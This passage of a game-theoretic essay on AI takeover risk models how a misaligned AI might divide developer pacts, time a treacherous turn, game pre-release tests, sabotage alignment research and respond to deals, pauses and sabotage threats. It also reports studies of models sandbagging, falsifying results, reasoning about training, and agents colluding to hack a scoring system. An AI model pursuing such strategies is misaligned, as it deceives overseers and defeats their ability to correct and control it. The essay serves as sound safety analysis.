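An aligned AI that made such offers half as often as a misaligned one would leave A with an *m* of one third and a price of about 4.2. If it made them a tenth as often, the price would be about 14. Developers could therefore protect the pact by training their systems never to offer help that depends on leaving it. Even if the training failed to align an AI, an offer would then be strong evidence of the failure. (A lab that learned this would surely look for a way to switch the AI off, but the example gives it only the choice between staying and leaving.)

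The price also rises with the harm from a disaster. Leaving adds ten percentage points to the risk, so if a disaster brings an extra loss *D*, the lower price becomes 0.7 + 0.1*D*. It is 10.7 if *D* is 100, and more than the whole prize if *D* is 1,000. A lab that takes the danger seriously is therefore more expensive to buy than one that sees a disaster only as a year of poor revenue.

In the framework of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the two labs have leverage over the AI only while they act together, and either lab can trade that leverage away for its own benefit.

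### Promises that cost nothing

The AI may not have to provide any help. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game or force anyone to act, but whose promises of payment the players believe. They prove that the outsider can bring about any equilibrium of the original game without paying anything.

Both labs staying out is already an equilibrium, so the AI promises each lab help worth 1 if that lab is the only one to stay out. If B joins, A now gets 47.8 by staying out and 47.5 by joining. If B stays out, A was already better off staying out. The same holds for B, so both labs stay out. Since neither is the only one out, the AI doesn't have to help either of them.

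*Game Theory As A Dark Art*, an online essay, describes a version of this trick in which a plutocrat wants the US Congress to pass a bill its members hate. The plutocrat announces that if the bill fails, a huge donation will go to the party that gave it the larger share of its votes. Neither party wants the other to get the money, so both have a reason to vote for the bill, and if it passes, the plutocrat pays nothing.

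A government could use the same method to save the pact, but the cost would depend on which model is right. If it promises 5 to any lab that joins alone, joining alone is worth 45.7, which beats the 45 from staying out. Each lab then joins regardless of what it expects the other to do, and because both join, the government pays nothing. Under the risk function, mutual joining is not an equilibrium, so the government would also have to pay each lab the 1.3 it could gain by leaving, or 2.6 in total.

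If the government and the AI both made their promises, each lab would want to do the opposite of its rival. One lab would probably end up inside the pact and the other outside it. The government and the AI would then both have to keep their promises, and nothing would deter the AI.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can see what the players do and that the players trust it to pay. The second assumption is doubtful for a misaligned AI, which would have little reason to keep a promise once it was in control. A promise to reward only a lone deserter would also look suspicious, since it is hard to see why an aligned AI would make it. The AI could promise more than 21.5 to compensate, because a larger promise costs it no more if it never has to pay. But the labs would then have to trust an AI they knew to be misaligned. Help delivered in advance avoids this problem, though the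 AI has to give something up to provide it.

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) lists ways besides bribery that a third party can break up a group whose cooperation would harm that party, including penalties and sabotaging communication. It applies them to both the stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Sabotage looks especially useful against this pact, because each lab needs to be 86% sure that its rival will cooperate. An AI that handled the labs' messages might only have to lower one lab's confidence to 80%.

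### What the rival can see

So far we have assumed that lab B does not notice A's departure. Suppose instead that B sees it and can leave too. B would leave, because it gets 45 outside and only 40.7 as the lone joiner. A then loses its advantage over B and gets 45 + *h* by leaving, so what A gives up by leaving, not counting *h*, rises from 0.7 to 2.5.

B could also pay A to stay in the pact. B would lose 2.5 if the pact collapsed, so it would pay up to that amount. The AI would then have to offer A more than 5, which is the total the pact adds to the two labs' combined payoff. The next table gives the least help that breaks the pact in each case.

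| What B can do | An aligned AI would make the same offer | The offer reveals misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing, because it doesn't notice** | 0.7 | 21.5 |
| **See A leave, and leave too** | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| **See the offer, and pay A to stay** | 5 | 45 |

Members of a real pact would therefore benefit from announcing any departure at once and showing each other every offer they receive. Sharing offers would also expose an AI that had promised each lab an exclusive advantage over the other.

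Seeing an offer does not help if B cannot wait for A's decision. Suppose both labs learn that the AI has offered A help worth 1, and they must choose simultaneously. A does better by staying out, whatever B does. B realizes this and stays out too, leaving A with 46, less than the 47.5 it had before the AI tried to bribe it. A would therefore like to refuse the offer in a way that B could believe.

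Economists have studied this kind of persuasion in contracts between one party and many others. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, traces the trouble with public offers to their effect on people who refuse. B is in that position here, because A's acceptance cuts B's payoff from staying in the pact from 47.5 to 40.7. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out the best scheme for a large class of such cases. The outsider ranks the parties and wins them over in order, starting with one that will accept regardless of what the others do. With only two labs, the AI pays A, and B then leaves without being paid.

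Secrecy can defeat this divide-and-conquer strategy. According to *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017), such offers can succeed when everyone can see them, but cannot arise in equilibrium when each party sees only its own offer, as long as a surprising offer does not change its beliefs about what the others have received. Secrecy does not protect the labs here, because the AI needs only one of them to leave. A hidden offer to A is the cheapest way to break the pact, and B goes on paying for a defence that no longer works.

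Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, study a close human parallel. A leader takes wealth from some people and shares part of it with others to buy their support, though joint resistance would deter the leader. They find that in theory, repeating the game can do little to help. So we shouldn't assume that two labs would stay united just because they expected to deal with each other for years.

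### Doubts about what the AI wants

The deterrence result relies on the sharp step at a 30% chance of success. Real labs would not know where the step was, because they would not know the AI's payoffs.

Suppose the labs think a misaligned AI's outside option is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50. The AI then attempts a takeover against the full pact if its outside option is below 20, which happens one time in four. The risk with both labs in the pact is 1%, so each gets 47.0, slightly more than the 46.8 it would get by leaving. The game is still an assurance game, but a lab now has to be about 96% sure that its rival will keep to the pact, up from 86%.

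If the range is 5 to 55, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because leaving the pact is worth 47.3 and staying in it is worth 46.9. The dilemma returns once the range extends about 21 either side of 30, so a small increase in uncertainty near that point can undo the pact.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of dividing line on people, in research motivated by climate change. In their game, ten students bought poker chips for a common pool, and each lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold. Each student could save money by leaving the purchases to others. The players exchanged proposals and pledges before buying, but these were not binding.

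The version in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) had 400 participants and compared uncertainty about the size of the loss with uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding it. When the threshold was fixed at 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and it made no significant difference whether players knew the exact size of the loss or only that it was between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the rest had at least an 80% chance of it.

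Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. Their theory predicted that this would happen at a range of about 16 chips.

| Possible thresholds | What happened to the ten groups |
|---|---|
| **150 exactly** | Eight avoided the loss |
| **145 to 155** | Four avoided it, and six had at least a 30% chance of doing so |
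| **140 to 160** | None avoided it |
| **135 to 165** | None avoided it |
| **100 to 200** | None avoided it, though one group reduced the risk by 7% |

These results are more encouraging for the pact than van Damme and Carlsson's theory. People who could talk usually coordinated when they knew where the danger began, and in the 2012 experiment 98% of players with a known threshold contributed at least as much as they had pledged. But the students had no third party trying to divide them, and the fall in cooperation between the second and third rows is alarming. Even an uncertain threshold may help, though. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports experimental evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

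The labs also have an advantage over the students because their pact is all or nothing. A student could save a euro by buying one chip fewer, which might change the risk only slightly. The pact lowers the AI's chance of success to 20%, when 30% would be low enough to deter it. This margin means the pact can still work when the labs are moderately unsure of the AI's payoffs. If labs could adjust their own contributions, they would be tempted to spend less and aim for 29%, which would deter the AI only if they had judged its outside option almost perfectly.

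Unlike a climate threshold, a misaligned AI might benefit from changing what the labs believe about it. If the labs come to think there is more than a 13.5% chance that a misaligned AI would be content to do nothing even without the pact, each does better by leaving, however well the pact would deter the AI otherwise. The same is true if they lower their estimate of the chance of misalignment from 20% to below 17.3%. A misaligned AI could therefore try to break the pact by passing its safety tests and appearing satisfied with its position, without making either lab an offer.

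## How an AI that can wait changes the value of safety spending and pauses

The AI in the two-lab example had only one chance to attempt a takeover. An AI that could choose when to act might behave well for as long as people could stop it and turn against them later, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect this, which is that developers would modify or shut down a misaligned AI that revealed its goals early.

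An AI that waits also risks having its goals changed or being replaced by its developers before it acts. According to *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025), an adversary does best to wait if the value of acting later makes up for what it loses by waiting and exceeds the value of its alternatives. Saklakov's model doesn't include this trade-off, because attempts never fail in it and an AI therefore gains nothing by waiting.

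### Now or later

Another invented example adds time to the analysis. An AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If it is, it can attempt a takeover now, with a 20% chance of success, or wait until it is more capable, when the chance is 80%. If it waits, there is a probability *r* that its developers correct its goals or replace it before it can make the attempt. Control is worth 1 to the AI, while failure and its outside option are each worth 0.

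An attempt now is worth 0.2 to the AI, and waiting is worth 0.8(1 − *r*). It therefore waits if *r* is below 75%.

At an *r* of 50%, waiting is worth 0.4, so the AI waits, and the risk of a takeover is 20% of 0.4, or 8%. A modeller who assumed that the AI always waits would calculate the risk as 16% × (1 − *r*), which is correct here. If the developers raise *r* to 80%, the same formula gives a risk of 3.2%. But waiting is then worth only 0.16, so the AI acts at once and the risk is 4%.

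| Chance of correction or replacement | Predicted takeover risk | Actual takeover risk | Chance of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| **80%** | 3.2% | 4% | 16% |
| **100%** | 0% | 4% | 16% |

Even if correction is certain, the risk remains 4%, because the AI acts before the correction arrives. This minimum is the chance that the AI is misaligned multiplied by the chance that an attempt would succeed today.

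In this example the AI values only control, so it always picks the moment that gives it the best chance of a takeover. A modeller who assumes some other timing can therefore underestimate the risk but never overestimate it.

An error of 0.8 percentage points is small, but the effect on the value of further safety work is larger. Each ten-point increase in *r* lowers the risk by 1.6 points until *r* reaches 75%, after which further increases have no effect. Work on present defences, such as monitoring and limits on what the AI can access, follows the opposite pattern. Suppose a lab halves the AI's present chance of success from 20% to 10%.

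| Chance of correction or replacement | Risk if an attempt now succeeds 20% of the time | Risk if it succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 8% | 8% |
| **80%** | 4% | 3.2% |
| **100%** | 4% | 2% |

Better defences make no difference in the first row because the AI was going to wait anyway. A lab that is poor at correcting its systems should improve that first, while a lab that is already good at correcting them should strengthen its present defences. The joint-response pact in the previous section is one such defence.

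### The cost of failed attempts

Raising *r* from 50% to 80% halves the risk of a takeover, a fall of 4 percentage points, but makes a failed attempt eight times as likely, a rise of 14 points. A failed attempt could still do great harm, and if it is more than 29% as bad as a takeover, the change leaves people worse off. Raising *r* from 70% to 80% lowers the takeover risk by only 0.8 points, so it does net harm if a failed attempt is more than about 5% as bad as a takeover.

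This sum leaves out what people would learn from early failures. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning*, an online discussion, suggests that an AI's plan might go wrong and "only" kill 100,000 people, and that the shock would make everyone else more cautious. A failure at one lab might also lead others to inspect their own systems before those became dangerous. Whether early failures are beneficial overall depends on how much harm they do and whether developers respond.

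### Would a misaligned AI hurry?

The essay *Can the AI afford to wait* makes the published argument closest to this example. Further training might change an AI's goals, or its developers might abandon it because another model has overtaken it. The essay suggests that such an AI would weigh how fast this "goal decay" happens against how fast its chance of success improves. The first attempts might therefore come from systems that are weaker than people expect and have many of the flaws of current ones.

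*A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* adds that the AI's successor may share some of its goals, in which case the AI loses less by being replaced. In the example with *r* at 80%, the AI would wait if it valued replacement by such a successor at more than 0.05. People might then see no early takeover attempt and face a more capable AI with similar aims.

An AI might also lower *r* itself. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a misaligned system that subtly sabotages alignment research because that research could expose it or change its goals. If sabotage reduced *r* from 80% to 70%, the AI would go back to waiting, and the risk would rise from 4% to 4.8%. Using AI systems to monitor one another may not solve this. In one result from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, monitoring becomes less reliable as misaligned systems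 spread among the monitors, and beyond a tipping point the misaligned systems take over the population.

Rival AI systems could push an AI to act early, just as the prospect of replacement does. Some writers picture a battle royale in which misaligned systems with incompatible goals must eventually defeat one another as well as humanity. Suppose an AI that defeats humanity then has an equal chance against every other contender. Its overall chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of contenders. If its chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year while the number of contenders grows by half, its overall chance rises by a third each year and it should wait. If the number of contenders triples each year instead, its overall chance falls by a third each year, and it does best to attack immediately, even with a 99% chance of failing against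 humanity.

On this argument, an AI that improves slowly has the most reason to hurry. The two-period AI would also hurry if its rivals multiplied fast enough. With *r* at 50%, waiting doubles its chance of a takeover, so it acts now if the number of contenders more than doubles in the meantime.

The argument is weaker if the contenders can form a lasting alliance or agree on a compromise between their goals, as some work on AI bargaining suggests. It also assumes that each AI wants everything. One reply to *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably consider other ways to get what it wants before risking a takeover. Another argues that the first dangerous systems probably would not reason well about when to act, in which case some would attack early and others would wait, whatever their incentives.

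There is little evidence that training produces this kind of patience by itself. Evaluators in TrojAI, a research programme on hidden behaviour in AI systems, trained agents in simple environments where the rewards favoured a treacherous turn. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), no such turn emerged naturally, although the team could easily plant one by tampering with the training data. This is mildly reassuring about simple agents, but it is weaker evidence about systems that can reason about their developers' plans.

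### Something to gain from coming forward

Correction could lower the risk only so far because the AI had nothing to lose. Suppose the developers offer a misaligned AI something worth 0.3, or 30% of the value of control, if it comes forward now and gives up any later attempt to take control. An AI that says nothing and is later replaced gets nothing.

| Chance of correction or replacement | Takeover risk without the offer | Takeover risk with the offer |
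|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 8% | 8% |
| **80%** | 4% | 0% |

With correction at 50%, waiting is worth 0.4 to the AI, so it turns the offer down. With correction at 80%, the offer is worth more than either waiting (0.16) or an immediate attempt (0.2), so the AI accepts. This improvement in correction lowers the risk by eight percentage points when the offer is available, but by only four when it isn't. A lab that tested the offer while its correction was weak might wrongly conclude that offers don't work.

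The AI also has to believe the offer. At an *r* of 80%, it accepts only if it thinks the developers are more than two-thirds likely to keep their word. Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle to such deals. It proposes paying a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, with most of the money held back until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. Developers could make up for the AI's doubt with a larger offer, but an implausibly large one would arouse suspicion.

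Redwood Research considers AI systems that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and can expect more capable models to make them obsolete. Such systems might settle for little. If an AI had a 1% chance of success now and a 95% chance of being replaced before it reached 80%, waiting would give it a 4% chance of success, and any credible offer it valued more than that chance would be enough.

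*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes further difficulties. A company may have no authority to promise an AI a share of the future. If AI improves quickly, developers may have little time between when they can control a system without a deal and when no deal they can offer will satisfy it. People can check evidence of misalignment immediately, but may be unable to tell until much later whether an AI has really given up on takeover. The lack of authority is a serious problem for the example, because few people could promise anything worth 30% of control over the world. A smaller offer could work for an AI that cares little about having more than a certain amount.

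An unconditional offer has a different effect. Suppose the AI receives 0.3 even if its developers replace it while it waits for a chance to attack. At an *r* of 80%, waiting is now worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it gets by giving up. The payment removes the AI's reason to hurry but not its reason to attempt a takeover, so it waits, and the takeover risk is 3.2%, as the risk function predicted.

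Anthropic's present policy is closer to the unconditional version. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and is exploring ways for past models to pursue their interests. One stated purpose is to reduce the risk that a model will misbehave to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

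*On model weight preservation* objects that keeping the weights of a dangerous model could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI might copy them out. One reply is to store them offline, as laboratories store smallpox. Secure storage would reduce the danger, but a model might not value preservation much if it expected never to run again.

### What a pause does to the timing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lowers the danger by letting safety work catch up. A pause also changes what an AI can gain by waiting. In the earlier case with *r* at 50% and no offer, if a pause limits the AI's later chance of success to 30% instead of 80%, waiting is worth only 0.15, so a misaligned AI makes its attempt immediately. The risk falls from 8% to 4%, rather than to the 3% that a modeller would predict by assuming that the AI still waits.

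The pause halves the risk, so it is worth having. But it also moves any attempt by the AI to the beginning, perhaps between the announcement and the date the pause takes effect. Developers should therefore strengthen their defences before announcing it. If they first cut the AI's present chance of success to 10%, the AI waits and the risk falls to 3%. Offering the AI something it values at 0.3 if it comes forward would reduce the risk to zero, although the same offer had no effect without the pause.

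These results depend on what the pause actually holds back:

- **A temporary pause.** Suppose the AI expects its chance of success to rise to 80% once the pause ends, and the pause adds a further 30% chance of correction. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the AI waits, and the risk is 5.6%.
- **A pause on new models only.** If existing systems keep gaining access and influence, the later chance of success may stay at 80%. With fewer new models to replace the AI, *r* might fall to 20%. The risk then rises to 12.8%, which is worse than having no pause.
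- **A slower release schedule.** *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* warns that slower training runs give an existing AI more time to plan before it has a competitor. If this raised its chance of success in an early attempt from 20% to 30%, the floor on the risk would rise from 4% to 6%.

A patient AI might therefore welcome some pauses. It could even try to provoke one, for example by making a rival system cause a frightening accident, if it expected the resulting rules to stop new competitors and leave it in place. To prevent this, a pause would have to limit the use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones, and researchers would have to use the time to examine the existing systems.

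### Sabotage between states

States might also slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others would expect them to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that sabotage has to stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack.

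*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a racing state wants to slow only its rival. But for the AI inside a threatened project, sabotage could also end its chances. Suppose a rival state has a 60% chance of wrecking the project before the AI reaches its later chance of success. With *r* at 50%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. The AI therefore acts now, and the takeover risk falls from 8% to 4%, while the chance of a failed attempt rises to 16%.

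A failed takeover attempt could have wider consequences here than in a pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states may threaten sabotage because they fear a rival's misaligned AI as well as the rival itself. A state that detected a failed takeover might conclude that its rival had lost control of its AI, and respond with attacks ranging from hacking to the destruction of data centres. *Against racing to AGI* raises the concern that better security could eventually rule out covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles.

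The threat can still reduce the risk of a takeover, but it gives the AI no reason to come forward. A state that relied on it would want strong present defences and a safe way to tell its rivals about a failed attempt, because without them the policy might start a war even if it prevented a takeover.

### What a quiet period shows

The more likely a misaligned AI is to have acted by now, the more strongly the absence of a takeover attempt suggests that AI systems are safe. In the basic example with *r* at 50%, a misaligned AI always waits, so a first period without an attempt leaves the chance of misalignment at 20%. With *r* at 80% and no offer, a misaligned AI always acts at once, so a first period without an attempt shows that the AI is aligned. Developers who thought the two kinds of behaviour equally likely should lower their estimate from 20% to about 11%.

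Tests before release raise the same problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it wants to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did so at random in 1% of tasks, a clean record in 1,000 tests would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can recognise a test and cares only about what happens after release, it behaves perfectly in all 1,000, and the chance stays at 50%.

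Suppose instead that the assistant cannot tell tests from real work, and gains from being released only if it can write insecure code. It then does best to misbehave in about one of every 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests, after which it introduces an average of ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. Realistic tests therefore catch most misaligned assistants and limit how often the rest misbehave. But if a real task is likely to contain an unmistakable sign that it is real, the assistant can behave perfectly until that sign appears, and extra tests will not catch it.

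Tests of ability can be just as uninformative. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* considers humans who would halt a highly capable AI if they discovered one. If such systems are fairly rare and hiding an ability has a small enough downside, every highly capable AI hides it, including an aligned one that values continuing to operate. People then learn little from a low score about what the AI can do, and even if they prove that it hid an ability, they can't conclude that it is misaligned. The paper recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

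### More labs and more public information

More labs could raise *r*, because new models would arrive more often, and would also mean more separate systems that might be misaligned. Suppose competition among five labs raises *r* from 50% to 80%, and each lab trains its own AI independently. Every misaligned system now acts immediately. The chance that at least one takes over is about 18%, compared with 8% for a single lab at the slower pace. There is also a 58% chance of at least one failed attempt.

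Those figures assume that all the attempts happen at the same time and that the systems do not help one another. They also hold each AI's chance of success fixed, although extra labs would give an escaped AI more places to run, and competition might lead each lab to cut its defences. If all five labs ran copies of one system and the copies acted as a single AI, the risk would stay at 4%. Replacing systems more often lowers the risk from each one but may not offset the added risk from having more of them.

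Public information can change the AI's decision too. Kovařík and colleagues point out that AI systems train on much of the internet and could learn about tests from it. They could also learn about published plans for monitoring, retraining and replacement this way. Suppose a lab has raised *r* to 80% but its AI still believes *r* is 60%, and the offer is again worth 0.3 to an AI that comes forward. The next table shows what happens to the takeover risk if the AI learns the true value of *r*.

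| | AI believes *r* is 60% | AI learns that *r* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **No offer** | 3.2% (it waits) | 4% (it acts now) |
| **Offer worth 0.3** | 3.2% (it waits) | 0% (it comes forward) |

A lab with nothing to offer the AI does better if the AI underestimates the chance that it will be corrected, but a lab that has made a good offer wants the AI to know how poor its prospects are if it refuses. Publishing details of current defences is riskier in both cases, because an AI might use them to improve its chance of success now.

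Secrecy would be hard to combine with the other policies. Labs need to see each other's progress to enforce a pause, and states need to see it before they can threaten a dangerous project. If a lab deliberately misled its AI about *r*, the AI might also stop believing the lab's offers. Outside inspectors could give labs and governments some of the information they need without publishing it, as long as the inspectors kept their reports from the systems they were inspecting.

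## Do present AI systems behave like players?

A game in which an AI decides whether to attempt a takeover assumes that the AI wants roughly the same things from day to day, foresees what people and other systems will do, and acts differently when its incentives change. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems that reason strategically, and even Pinter's AI employee has to know what its useful work is worth. Researchers can check these assumptions on real systems, and so far they have good evidence that current systems anticipate others, mixed evidence that they respond to incentives, and very little evidence that they have stable aims of their own.

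### Anticipating others

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal, which could be a lie, and a private action. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 on a scale that the models never saw.

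In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude also influenced what its opponents expected. At low stakes its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually did more than it had announced. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust in order to exploit it. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to "poor self-calibration" in a game it went on to lose.

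Cleaner evidence comes from a simpler game, in which each player picks a number between 0 and 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero, which is the equilibrium. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran this game on 28 models, 50 times for each kind of opponent described in the prompt. When the opponents were described as AI models instead of humans, 21 of the models guessed lower, and the typical guess among those 21 fell from 20 to 0.

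Kim calls this self-awareness, which seems too strong. Researchers have used the game for three decades, and a model could have learned from their papers that people tend to guess in the twenties or thirties. Still, the models adjusted their choices to whom they thought they were facing, which a player in a game must at least be able to do.

### What a role can show

Payne told the models which roles to play and what was at stake, and a model that plays a ruthless leader well need not be ruthless itself. These games show that a system can plan, bluff and forecast to pursue an aim it was given, but they can't show whether it would pursue one that nobody gave it, which is the case that matters for misalignment.

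Goals assigned in a model's instructions can still cause trouble. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a model that sometimes falsified measurements, broke promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests to keep its abilities and pursue a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. Bergemann and colleagues' theory of AI systems that hide their abilities therefore describes something that already happens, at least in tests, although a careless or malicious user may have to supply the motive.

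### When the incentives change

Twelve of the nuclear games had a deadline and nine did not. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The highest level it reached in a typical game was 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 (beyond a threat to strike the enemy's homeland) with one. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one, although its typical highest level stayed at about 850.

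A player that will certainly lose on a known date has good reason to gamble before then, so GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is roughly what game theory predicts. But the deadlines came with different stories, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate their effects from those of the stories. GPT-5.2 was also so passive in the open-ended games that it lost every one, which is hard to explain if it wanted to win. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing badly. The models may have thought that any concession would ruin their reputation, or training may have made surrender an option they hardly consider.

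*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, and each follows one of six simple two-player games. In the main results, each model played both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time.

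The scenarios include 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 assurance games. The table shows how often some of the models reached mutual cooperation.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
| **Average of 15 models** | 47% | 57% |

Gemini and Grok look like self-interested players, though Grok seems to expect the worst of its partner. Claude's pattern fits a player that cares equally about both sides, even though it cooperates less where cooperation is in its own interest. With the payoffs in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, pacing never lowers the two developers' combined payoff, whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, pacing against a rival that races cuts the combined payoff from 4 to 2, so even an unselfish player might hesitate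 to pace.

A modeller who can choose the payoffs after seeing an AI's choices can explain almost any pattern in them by treating the AI as a player. That description becomes useful only if payoffs inferred from one set of choices predict the next set.

Cobben and colleagues also changed the rules of the games for six of the models. One game was Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. The crash rate rose from 6% to 38% when the models were told about an agreement, and to 26% when they could exchange messages. Models often went straight when they expected the other side to swerve, anticipating its move and trying to take advantage of it as a player would.

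Another change, adding private recommendations from a neutral mediator, had the opposite implication. It raised the share of best outcomes across all six games from 62% to 93%, which the models could not have reached without cooperating in most of the prisoner's dilemmas. A recommendation doesn't change the payoffs, so a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore it. The models seem to have followed the advice more than their incentives.

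### Do the aims hold still?

A player with fixed aims should make the same choice however the payoffs are described, but the models often don't. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. When they presented the prisoner's dilemmas as numbers alone, the models defected about 91% of the time.

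The models' choices can be partly defended, because a story about autonomous weapons brings to mind deaths and accidents that a table of numbers leaves out, and a system that cared about those things would have reason to choose differently. But the numbers had a large effect on several models even when the story was still there. Those models lost between 15 and 30 points, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet barely changed.

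Payne found that the three models' styles resembled those that earlier models from the same companies had shown in a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. This is evidence of a stable temperament, which could help a modeller predict behaviour, but it does not show that the models have aims of their own.

While reviewing transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) came across something closer to a lasting aim. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For instance, it sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

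An AI that waits for a better moment to attempt a takeover, like the one in the previous section, needs this kind of foresight. GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman point out that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve goals its developers did not want.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking in training, where a model can score well by working out what its environment rewards. If so, the reasoning may reflect how the model learned to pass tests more than any long-term goal. The ability would still be worrying in a system with bad goals.

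### Agents that joined forces without permission

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill, not playing national leaders in a story. Many did not know that their tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass without solving the task.

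Some of the agents' written reasoning closely resembles the takeover inequality. One agent had proposed an experiment that might reveal more about the scoring. When its own turn came, it called the experiment off because it judged that its version would help only in the fewer than 5% of cases where an existing method failed, and might spoil its task more than 20% of the time.

Other agents took such risks, perhaps because they had little to lose. Agents who organised the experiments looked for volunteers that had nearly used up their budget for the task. They also argued that an agent that had already spoiled its chances had nothing to lose. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to stop early, but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects might be "already near zero". The AI in the first section's example also took a risk once its outside option had worsened. But the recruitment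 of volunteers was not a controlled experiment, because the organisers chose which agents to ask and put pressure on them.

The volunteers also gave up their own chances for the benefit of others, which a self-interested player would not do. Perhaps the group is more like a player than any one agent is. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and Salib and Goldstein had suggested that copies with the same goal might act as one. But these copies also ignored each other's requests, overwrote each other's work and got into disputes. Some took elaborate steps to prove who they were, which a group with a single mind would not need to do.

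The incident is weaker evidence about aims. The agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set, and the investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They warn that these readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have made the attackers seem better coordinated than they were.

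### Sensible choices from false beliefs

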